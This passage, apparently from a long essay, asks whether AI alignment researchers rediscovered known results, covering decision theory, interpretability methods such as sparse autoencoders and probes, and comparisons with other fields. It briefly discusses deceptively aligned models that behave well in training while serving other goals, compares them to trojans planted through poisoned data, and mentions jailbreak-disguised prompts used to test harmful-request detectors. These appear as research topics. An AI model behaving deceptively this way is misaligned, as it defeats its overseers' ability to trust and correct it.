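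He may have missed a proof as well. Wentworth dealt only with choices between certain outcomes, and called the extension to uncertain ones "a wide-open problem". In 2001 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had circulated a theorem that covers part of it. If an agent's preferences between lotteries meet suitable versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions other than completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

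the agent likes X at least as much as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in U

If we think of the agent as a committee, it accepts Y in place of X only if no member expects to be worse off. The theorem doesn't settle Wentworth's whole conjecture, because it takes the probabilities as given and assumes independence, which he hoped to derive from the absence of sure losses. But it would have given him a precise place to start.

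Economists may never have proved the result Wentworth credited to them, that markets in general have no utility function. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* reported that he and Ryan Kidd had searched the economics literature for a proof and found only a paper that ruled out utility functions of one restricted form, and that a bounty for other papers had also turned up nothing. He considered Wentworth's version an original result that nobody had formally written down. If he is right, citing economists made the claim look better established than it was, because readers would assume a proof existed.

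The discussion under Thornley's post produced more rediscoveries. One reader conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences behaves as if it rolled a die to choose a utility function before each game, and prefers A to B only if every possible function ranks A higher. Thornley replied with a roughly matching theorem from a published paper. Another reader proposed representing such an agent by a list of utility functions, but said he didn't know if his "theorem" was true. Elsewhere in the thread, people linked to work by Aumann, Bewley and Dubra's group. Someone also quoted economists who represent a bargaining coalition with one utility function per member, an idea close to Wentworth's committee. The comments supplied the references that a referee might have asked for, but four years after *Why Subagents?*.

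### The 2019 argument and contracts

Wentworth's committee avoids the pump from A+ to B to A, but Thornley noticed that it misses a gain. Suppose it holds A, and someone offers B for A, then A+ for B. One member vetoes the first trade, so the committee keeps A when it could have had A+.

Wentworth later decided that he had been wrong for a related reason. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, he credited Soares with persuading him. The new example has John and David sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

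| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

When they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. When they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. If this happens one time in ten, each gains 0.1 in average utility.

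The contract fills the gap in their joint preferences, so Wentworth and Lorell argued that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. The 2019 model allowed direct swaps of goods but no contracts. Economists already distinguish markets by the contracts that traders can make. They call a market with a full set of contracts "complete", and the sequel's alternative title, "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences", borrows that term.

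The sequel lists several of its weaknesses. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, and then no contract may suit them all. They also have to plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Older literature can supply other limits of this sort. For example, a reader who knew more economics added the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, under which traders with private information can't always complete every deal that would benefit both sides.

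Thornley objected that the argument covers only agents that judge each trade by itself. An agent that looks ahead will accept B on the way to A+, so it gains nothing from a contract, while an agent that doesn't look ahead won't know what it missed and has no reason to change. He granted that a designer or a training process might notice the loss and complete the agent's preferences for it. This is a real possibility for AI systems, but the original claim was that agents would complete their own preferences.

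Wentworth (2024) later tried again in a much more restricted setting, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Each action leads to exactly one next state, and the agent cares only about the state at a fixed final time. Readers can therefore see what the theorem covers before they apply it.

### Resolute choice and updateless decision theory

Thornley's rule belongs to an older debate about whether an agent should let past plans and options affect its choices. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which an agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it considered only what lay ahead. A user in Arepo's thread about reinvented wheels claimed that this idea anticipated updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong in 2009. The same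 user thought that Spohn had anticipated logical decision theory.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a complete set of responses to everything it might observe, and judges the policy by the beliefs it had before observing anything. Imagine that a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you see heads, paying gains you nothing. Judged from before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

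½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

An updateless agent therefore pays. A resolute agent that heard about the game before the toss would adopt the same plan and also pay, so up to this point the two agents match closely.

The two ideas differ if you first hear about the game after the coin has landed. You have no earlier plan to be resolute about, but an updateless agent still pays because it asks which policy would have been best. Updateless decision theory also treats the agent's choice as the output of a procedure that a predictor or a copy may be running too. McClennen's idea includes commitment to a policy, but not this account of what the agent controls.

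The match with Spohn has a similar limit. Logical decision theory is Yudkowsky's name for a family that includes timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second box containing $1,000. Under Spohn's theory, you leave the $1,000 because the state of mind that produces your choice also caused the prediction. Yudkowsky's theory gives the same answer. But if two teams that have never met happen to write identical programs, neither program's state causes the other's, so Spohn's causal graph has no arrow to connect them. Yudkowsky's graph can connect them through a node for the result of their shared computation.

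In both cases, the older work contains a central part of the newer theory but not all of it. A more exact comparison is difficult because the newer theories are vague. The user who proposed the matches found it unclear how either was formally specified, and had noticed people using "UDT" in different senses.

Newcomers who don't know about resolute choice also miss the objections to it. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that Gustafsson's book has a section against resolute choice. Gustafsson needs that section because his money pump argument for completeness assumes that only reachable options matter. Updateless agents reject that assumption when they pay the $100, so anyone who accepts updateless decision theory already has a reason to doubt his argument. Updateless decision theory and the money pump for completeness had both been popular on LessWrong for years, and a reader who knew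 the debate over resolute choice could have noticed the tension between them much earlier.

### Finite factored sets

Work on the same question can also be mistaken for work with the same results. In a LessWrong discussion about duplicated work, a commenter complained that the forum's knowledge of causality did not go beyond a textbook by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the standard theory of causal graphs. The commenter's example was finite factored sets, a framework by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers using Pearl's method usually start with a list of variables and work out which ones cause which. Researchers in causal representation learning study how to find suitable variables, for instance from the pixels of an image.

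Garrabrant's framework also doesn't need a fixed list. It starts with a set of possible outcomes and looks for ways to split it into independent factors. Two coin tosses have four outcomes, which you can describe equally well by the two coins or by the first coin and whether the two match. If the two coins are the factors, "match" depends on both, so the framework places each coin before "match" in time. If the factors are the first coin and "match", then "match" comes before the second coin. Patterns of statistical independence can help show which description is right.

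A reader took the critic's complaint to mean that academic work had already subsumed the framework, and asked for the page that showed this. The critic denied having meant that, and claimed that the two approaches shared a motivating question, that hundreds of academics were working on it, and that someone who hadn't read their work was unlikely to produce anything new. The defender replied that Garrabrant knew Pearl's work and had deliberately extended it, and that the survey the critic had linked described the problem of choosing variables but didn't solve it.

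On this evidence, finite factored sets aren't a rediscovery of Pearl's theory, because Garrabrant knowingly built on it. It's unclear whether they repeat anything in causal representation learning, since neither side named a theorem that appears in both. The defender agreed with the critic that alignment researchers are insular, don't know the literature and often rediscover known results.

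## Did AI safety researchers repeat earlier interpretability work, and did it matter?

The most detailed accusation of rediscovery in alignment research is a 2023 LessWrong post about interpretability by Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT. He wrote that AI safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. He had also co-written a survey of the wider interpretability field, and safety researchers had done a significant part of the work covered in only 4 of its 21 subsections. Casper paired each newer idea with an older one, and some of his pairs match much better than others.

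### Superposition and entanglement

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. Chris Olah and colleagues described such neurons in image models in 2017 and called them "polysemantic" in 2020. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features (patterns it recognises) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron.

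Take a layer with two neurons, so that its activations x are a point on a plane. Suppose it stores three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ are arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The network adds up the arrows for the features that are present, and checks for each feature by computing the dot product of x with its arrow:

| Features present | x · d₁ | x · d₂ | x · d₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
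| 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| 1 and 2 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a positive value counts as a detection, the network is correct when one or two features are present but misses all three when they occur together. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely present at the same time.

Casper complained that machine learning already had a word for this problem. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written about "entanglement" in 2012, and by 2022 there was enough work on it for a survey. A disentangled network represents each thing that varies in the data, such as an object's shape or colour, in a separate unit. Casper also cited a 1989 paper on "distributed coding", which studied how to represent more concepts than there are dimensions. He thought the newer vocabulary had isolated a generation of researchers from useful methods.

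He didn't claim that Olah's group was unaware of all this. Their 2020 article mentioned entanglement, though without a citation, and a 2022 follow-up by several of the same researchers discussed earlier work much more thoroughly, so this was mostly a case of renaming.

Entanglement and superposition are different claims, so this isn't pure renaming either. If two features have perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The features are entangled, but rotating the axes separates them completely. Three features stored in two neurons are in superposition, and no rotation will separate them. Separating them requires a method that looks for more directions than there are neurons.

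A closer precursor is a 2016 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. They used the word "superposition" too, and treated the embedding of an ambiguous word as a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ a · v(tie, the garment) + b · v(tie, the drawn match) + …

Arora and colleagues recovered a word's separate meanings with sparse coding, which learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each word's embedding from a few of them. Safety researchers later applied much the same idea to language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites the published version of Arora's paper as an earlier use of this approach.

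A 2022 paper presented a method for making networks less entangled by having the neurons in a layer compete. Casper's more specific complaint was that it said too little about precedents. Competition of this kind was an old idea, and even AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used a form of it.

One commenter saw nothing wrong with two groups using different names, since the names could help distinguish the groups' slightly different perspectives even if the formal content was the same. He also doubted that the entanglement papers had made the same points or run very similar experiments, and asked for an example of someone claiming as new a result that was already in another person's paper. Casper didn't give one for superposition. He replied that the terminology had confused him, and that the entanglement researchers had produced useful methods for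 building interpretable networks while the safety community had not. This is some evidence that the split did harm, but it doesn't show that anyone had rediscovered a known result.

### Circuits, programs and causal scrubbing

Much of mechanistic interpretability consists of finding circuits, groups of components inside a network that together perform some task. Casper divided this work into guessing what program the components implement and testing the guess. He argued that the guessing closely resembles program synthesis, in which software writes a program to match given inputs and outputs. Guessing from the network's internal structure is more like translating between programming languages. Textbooks already cover both problems and how badly the known methods scale. Casper concluded that safety researchers were solving toy problems by hand when the real difficulty was automating the guesses.

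A commenter replied that researchers might well benefit from reading about program synthesis, but that calling this "reinventing" was far too strong. Work on toy problems had often led to theories that helped with real ones. Another pointed out that Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, had openly compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled program. Casper thought they had drawn the analogy without taking any methods from it. But he admitted that the existing methods for turning networks into programs had not scaled well either. A safety researcher who had read all of this literature would have better understood how hard the problem was, but would still have had no way to solve it.

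For the testing step, Casper praised causal scrubbing, a method Redwood Research had published in 2022. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some differences between inputs should not matter for a given component. To test this, the researcher replaces that component's activations with those from another input that should be equivalent, and checks whether the network still performs as well.

A reader noticed that causal scrubbing resembled work by Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts on causal abstraction. Their method tests whether the parts of a simple causal model of the task have the same effects as the corresponding parts of the network. Like causal scrubbing, it swaps in activations from other inputs, but it checks that the output changes as the simple model predicts. One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that the team had been "quite familiar" with this work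 before writing and considered theirs importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it and hoped to fix this in a forthcoming paper. On that account, the team had not rediscovered the earlier work, but the original post did not tell readers that a related method existed.

### Truth probes and trojans

Casper described some of his other objections as nitpicks. One concerned contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. It trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on pairs of opposite answers to the same question. If p⁺ is the probability the probe gives to "yes" being correct and p⁻ the probability it gives to "no", training minimises

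[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Neither term requires knowing which answers are true. Casper would have called the method "contrastive probing" and described it as "self-supervised" instead of "unsupervised", since it relies on the pairing. He also complained that the paper did not discuss the literature on probes, which included at least one 2021 paper that had already tried probing without supervision. He didn't claim that the earlier paper contained this training objective.

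Casper also linked deceptive alignment to trojans. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal for now. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Casper considered detecting and removing the two to be almost the same technical problem. One reader called this a big stretch, because deception depends on the reasoning behind a behaviour, and a deceptive model may behave much like an honest one. Casper acknowledged that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans, so they were using earlier work deliberately.

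### Two communities studying language models

The history in Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) explains how the two groups could have overlooked each other's work. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of neural language models since at least 2016, and held a popular workshop on the subject from 2018. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on computer vision. The standard technique in that field was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect a model's output, but evidence was growing that such maps could mislead. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the mechanistic approach "crucial and novel within computer vision".

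Olah's group moved to language models in 2021, and many others followed. Their aims directly continued existing work in NLP, but newcomers often didn't know this. Popular guides for newcomers often covered the literature only from 2021 or 2022 onward. Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers' research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers were unaware of it.

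The clearest error that Saphra and Wiegreffe report is about activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which components matter. Nanda's widely read guide credited this technique to a 2022 paper, but two groups, including Geiger's, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide did not mention this earlier work, but the 2022 team may have known about it.

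More often, Saphra and Wiegreffe describe old debates starting again:

- NLP researchers argued in 2019 about whether attention, the weight a model gives to each word it draws on, explains its output. Newer researchers again presented attention patterns as explanations, though they more often confirmed them by intervening on the model.
- Early papers linked single neurons to sentiment or grammar, and critics replied that you can't reduce a large model to the sum of its parts. Work on circuits ran into the same difficulty.
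- Probes were popular until critics noticed that many studies lacked a proper baseline. Without one, some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

Both authors had worked in the older field, so they may have been quicker to notice what it had already done than what it had missed. Their examples still make a stronger case than Casper's because they include methods and objections that apply directly to the newer work. The gap mattered only if the newer researchers ran into problems that the older literature would have helped them avoid.

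### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

The best test is the sparse autoencoder, the method that became popular in 2023, after two teams applied it to language models within weeks of each other. It tries to undo superposition by converting a layer's activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilding x from z:

z = σ(xW + b)
x̂ = zV + c

Here σ sets small values to zero, W and V are learned tables of weights, and b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises

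‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in z)

Researchers hope that each entry of z will correspond to one concept. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but they must work out afterwards what each entry means, usually by asking a language model to write the labels.

A linear probe is much simpler. You collect examples that do and don't contain a concept, and fit one direction in activation space that separates the two groups. The difference in means is simpler still, since it only subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it.

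*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using 500 concepts at each of four sites in two models, with 144 generated training examples per concept. It measured how well each method could detect a concept in new text and steer the model into writing about it. The detection score is the probability that a passage containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its fluency and whether it followed the instruction. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings.

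| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The autoencoder did badly at detection unless researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, and even then it barely beat a classifier that only counts words. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor result to the features' automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. In steering, the autoencoder beat the linear probe, but asking the model in plain English worked far better than any of the simple interventions on its activations.

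Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions under which autoencoders might help a probe. They tested 113 classification tasks with little data, with unbalanced data and with wrong labels. They also tested eight of the tasks on examples unlike those in training. Their main test was whether a researcher with five standard methods would gain anything by adding autoencoder probes. For each task, they chose the method that scored best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding these probes slightly lowered average performance. None of the harder conditions gave autoencoders a consistent advantage.

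One feature failed because it detected the English phrase "living room" instead of the idea of a living room. Its score dropped from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 when the team translated the text into French.

An earlier report had found autoencoder probes slightly ahead on a single dataset. Kantamneni's team partly reproduced such an advantage. Autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when they read only the last token (a word or piece of a word), and on 19.6% when they could use every token. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also use every token. In the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that promising results repeatedly "would disappear" after they looked hard for a strong baseline.

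The result that changed most people's plans came from Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team had once said in a progress update that its two main goals were scaling up autoencoders and studying their basic science. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the safety task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks.

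Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the harder test. One autoencoder feature wasn't enough for a probe to fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features did fit it, but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ than on x, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded information the task needed. Smith and colleagues decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority, citing this experiment, the other negative results, and known flaws in the method.

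Sam Marks, who had worked on an application of autoencoders, disputed what the experiment tested. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts isn't necessarily more reliable than one that uses many. He would have preferred a test in which people read the features and chose which ones a classifier could use. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. Marks's objection limits what the probing results show about the features, but it doesn't help someone who needs a detector for harmful requests.

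In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders in which either the feature directions or the pattern of activations was constrained to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A good score on these measures is therefore poor evidence that training has discovered anything, although better measures might show a difference.

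In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly defended autoencoders, blaming the AxBench steering result largely on bad labels. They relabelled features by matching them with the tags people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. With the best-matching features, steering came close to the score Wu's team had reported for LoRA, a form of retraining that needs little compute, but still fell short of prompting. The comparison with LoRA is a little generous because its score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. The method also depends on labelled examples, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

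### Would the older literature have predicted this?

Some of the earlier work would have helped AI safety researchers. By 2019, NLP researchers had learned that a probing result means little without a baseline, and that random representations can be surprisingly hard to beat. The 2026 experiments with partly random autoencoders apply that lesson to a new method. Critics of probes had also warned that a model may contain information it doesn't use. AxBench illustrates this, since linear probes were among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering with it.

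The research on entanglement contained an even more direct warning. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can disentangle data without labels unless it makes assumptions about the data and the model. They then trained more than 12,000 models, mostly on simple images, and found no clear evidence that disentangled representations let later classifiers learn from fewer examples. The theorem doesn't rule out sparse autoencoders, which assume that few features are active at once. But the experiments gave researchers a reason to test early whether separating the features would make classification easier.

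The older literature was less helpful for predicting which method would perform best. Critics of probes had mainly questioned whether they reveal how a model works, not whether they classify well. Smith's team knew about probes but was still surprised by how well they detected harmful intent. Kantamneni's team had expected autoencoders to help when data was scarce or noisy, and no earlier experiment on large language models contradicted this.

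Running these comparisons in late 2023 might have saved researchers a good deal of work. Kantamneni and colleagues listed eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing with the newer designs. Researchers had mostly judged their designs by other measures, such as how accurately they reconstructed the activations. It's harder to say how much of the delay in running the comparisons came from not knowing the earlier literature. Smith's team attributed the effort put into autoencoders to the hope that they would reveal all of a model's concepts, including ones nobody had thought to look for. A probe can't do that, so someone who knew every paper on probing could reasonably have chosen to work on autoencoders too.

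The corrections also came from both communities. Geiger and Potts, whose work the causal scrubbing team forgot to cite, co-wrote AxBench. Nanda co-wrote both Kantamneni's paper and the DeepMind report.

### What the newer work achieved

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with a real advance in its work on induction heads. Attention heads are the components that let a language model draw information from earlier in a text. NLP researchers had already described heads that behave in predictable ways, but mostly one at a time. In 2022 a team at Anthropic explained how heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Given the sequence A B A, one head adds to the model's representation of B the information that the previous token was A. When the model processes the second A, another head uses that information to locate B and raises the probability that B comes next. Studying either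 head alone would not reveal this interaction. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that the work excited NLP researchers too.

Autoencoders have been most useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Smith's team used them to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, so a probe could have told them apart by formatting alone. Kantamneni's team used one to find sentences wrongly marked as correct in a standard grammar dataset. On those sentences, a single autoencoder feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the dataset's labels. However, Kantamneni's team found that logistic regression could also have led them to the errors, and Smith's team thought that with more time they might have noticed the formatting without autoencoders.

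Marks would instead use autoencoders to remove a known bias when no labelled data isolates it. His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and has come to rely on their gender. With an autoencoder, a person can read descriptions of the features the classifier uses and switch off those related to gender. He knew of only one other technique that worked under these conditions. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, which made Marks less confident that his method would succeed on harder cases, where there is no list of words to delete.

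## Does rediscovery damage a field's credibility with outsiders?

Experts come across more unfamiliar work than they have time to check, so they look for quick signs that an author is reliable. A missing reference to a standard result is a bad sign, because an expert may infer that the author has probably missed others and that the paper's unusual claims aren't worth checking. A rediscovery could therefore lead experts to skip a young field's new work too.

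An example with invented numbers shows when this reasoning is sound. Suppose half the authors an expert encounters are reliable, and that 30% of the reliable authors' surprising claims are right, compared with 2% of the other authors'. On average, 16% of surprising claims are right. If checking a claim takes a day, and a correct one is worth ten days of the expert's own work, any claim with more than a 10% chance of being right is worth checking.

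Now the expert notices that the authors have missed a standard result. If 10% of reliable authors would miss it, and 60% of unreliable ones, then

P(reliable | missed it) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The chance that the surprising claim is right drops to about 6%, so the expert can reasonably move on. But if the authors trained in another discipline, where even reliable people would miss the result half the time, the chance that they are reliable is about 45% and the chance that the claim is right is about 15%. In that case, the expert should still check it.

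Experts who judge outsiders as they would judge their own students will therefore dismiss too much. They will also misjudge researchers who knew the earlier result but didn't cite it, as the causal scrubbing team said it had done, or whose new claim calls for a different skill. Someone who rederives a textbook theorem may still run a good experiment. Missing a known result gives the most reason to doubt a new claim when the result bears directly on that claim, because the older literature may already contain an objection.

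### A referee's report on functional decision theory

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published much of his report for a philosophy journal on a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. The paper presented functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. If a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, the theory recommends refusing, because a blackmailer who was good at predicting you would probably have left you alone if the theory recommended that.

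Schwarz called this advice insane, but he didn't count his disagreement as a reason to reject the paper, and he recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it because it still had serious problems after one round.

His clearest complaint about the paper's use of the literature was that it didn't mention two earlier proposals that closely resembled its theory and were motivated by similar cases, Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory" and the one in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. He also thought the paper attacked rival theories with well-known examples but left out the published replies. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, for instance, had defended evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it would be evidence for, against the medical cases the paper used. The paper also left out nearly all the detailed versions of causal decision theory, which judges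 an act by its effects.

Most of his other objections would have stood even with a perfect bibliography:

- The theory asks what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output that it doesn't in fact give. By the usual rules of mathematics, anything follows from a false mathematical statement, so the box in Newcomb's problem would be both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares had flagged this as their main open question.
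- Parts of the paper asked what would happen if you performed an act, and other parts asked what would happen if the theory recommended it. The answers can differ.
- The paper claimed that its agents "outperform" others, but this depends on the comparison. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, people known to refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats.

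The paper's use of a theorem by James Joyce had both kinds of fault. Joyce had derived causal decision theory from conditions on an agent's preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares claimed they could easily adapt his proof. Schwarz doubted that their theory met the theorem's first two conditions. One requires, roughly, that when you suppose you perform an act, you become certain that you perform it. But if you suppose that the theory recommends refusing blackmail, you will expect not to be blackmailed, and so to have nothing to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares knew Joyce's result but may have overlooked its conditions.

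Schwarz wrote that the paper failed mainly because its presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". He denied that it failed because outsiders wrote it, and he admired many of Yudkowsky's blog posts. His report shows that missing references can count against a paper, but he still considered the arguments. Referees, however, have to read what they agree to review. An expert who stops reading because of the gaps will rarely write a blog post about it, so published accounts mostly come from people who kept reading.

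Even the experts who engage have limited time. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* after Carl Shulman suggested a "low-time-commitment" way to understand why academics and rationalists disagreed. MacAskill asked readers to take the note as a sign of respect and warned that he probably wouldn't have time to answer comments.

Some forum members treated Schwarz much as experts treat outsiders. In the LessWrong thread *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, one reader protested that articles on Arbital, a site where alignment writers explained their ideas, had already dealt with his points. Another thought academic philosophers were nearly incapable of noticing their assumption that how you got into a situation doesn't affect what you should do in it. A third answered that it was premature to blame philosophers' rigidity, because the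 paper's argument seemed to need unusual, unstated views about the mind or existence.

### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Experts can also lose patience with a field because of how it treats the work they bring to it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which a person and a robot play a game for a shared reward. Only the person knows what earns the reward, so the robot must infer it from the person's actions. The game is therefore a problem of partial observability, where the challenge is to act well without seeing everything that matters.

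In late 2022 at the earliest, Hadfield-Menell argued about the work's reception for five days on Twitter, mainly with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said that people in the community had rejected the model because they took it for a proposed solution to alignment, when he had meant it as a precise language for describing a class of problems that could probably be solved. As a result, he thought, alignment research had "shockingly little connection" to work on partial observability. He expected at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong to have a similar experience.

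Habryka replied that LessWrong had more than 100 posts and 500 comments on the subject, and that at least five people had worked on it full-time for years. He had read the paper more than five times himself. He thought critics were responding to Stuart Russell, a better-known co-author who had publicly promoted the approach as a framework for building AI. He added that Hadfield-Menell had apparently never corrected the misreading on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell said he had explained it to many of the site's members in person, and that seeing how the site treated academics had discouraged him from posting.

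Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's research centre, agreed with parts of both accounts. The forum had discussed the idea at length, and Hadfield-Menell had not joined in. But Rohin Shah, another researcher from the centre, had felt the need to write that the model was "not meant to be a blueprint", which Chan took as evidence that the misreading was widespread. Habryka's figures are evidence against the claim that people ignored the work, but they don't measure whether people understood it or whether it led them to the literature on partial observability.

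Hadfield-Menell gave his experience of this dispute as part of the reason he had kept his distance, although nobody in it accused LessWrong of rediscovering the model. He also described an economist who posted a paper on alignment, met many objections to its assumptions, and as far as he knew never worked on the subject again. He wouldn't identify the economist, and Habryka doubted that the story was accurate. If specialists do leave for such reasons, the forum loses the readers most likely to recognise an old result, and so becomes more likely to repeat one.

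### Tai's formula

In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published a paper by Mary Tai on measuring the area under a curve. Doctors use such areas to summarise how a patient's blood sugar rises and falls after a dose of glucose. If a doctor takes readings y₀, y₁, …, yₙ at times t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, the method joins them with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath:

area = Σ ½ (yᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)

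With readings of 5, 9, 8 and 6 after 0, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the strips have areas of 210, 255 and 420, which add up to 885. This method is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus. Wikipedia cites a letter by Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson, "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule", published in the same journal that October.

People still tell the story as a joke. Twenty years later, Baio (2014) made fun of it in *Ground-breaking!?*, writing that anyone who had taken basic calculus should recognise the rule. The formula is correct, but people ridicule the claim to have invented it.

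A mathematician would probably have been right to distrust other diabetes papers on this one topic. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995) wrote in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research* that, judging from several recent articles, many investigators seemed unclear about how to calculate, use and present these areas. One question was whether to subtract the starting value first. In the example above, subtracting it lowers the area from 885 to 285, so two clinics could report very different figures for the same patient. But the mistake is weak evidence about whether diabetes researchers can measure blood sugar or run a trial. Outsiders could also judge diabetes research by decades of other results. A single embarrassing paper would probably do more harm to a field that had published only a few dozen.

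### Econophysics

Econophysics is a closer comparison, because the complaint there was about a whole young field. In econophysics, a name that dates from 1995, physicists apply the methods of their discipline, especially statistical physics, to economic questions. *Introduction to Statistical Physics outside Physics* reports that economists at one of the field's conferences accused the physicists of "re-inventing the economic wheels". It still answers "yes" when it asks whether economics welcomes physicists, and it quotes Harry Markowitz, a Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote that outsiders had made substantial contributions to economics and finance before.

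The best-known criticism of econophysics came from four economists sympathetic to the field. In *Worrying trends in econophysics*, Gallegati, Keen and colleagues (2006) credited it with important empirical work but raised four concerns. The first was that physicists didn't know what economists had already done. The others were weak statistics, too much faith in universal laws, and poor theoretical models.

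The statistical complaint would have damaged the field's reputation by itself. Econophysicists often look for power laws, in which the share of cases larger than x is

P(X > x) = C · x^(−α)

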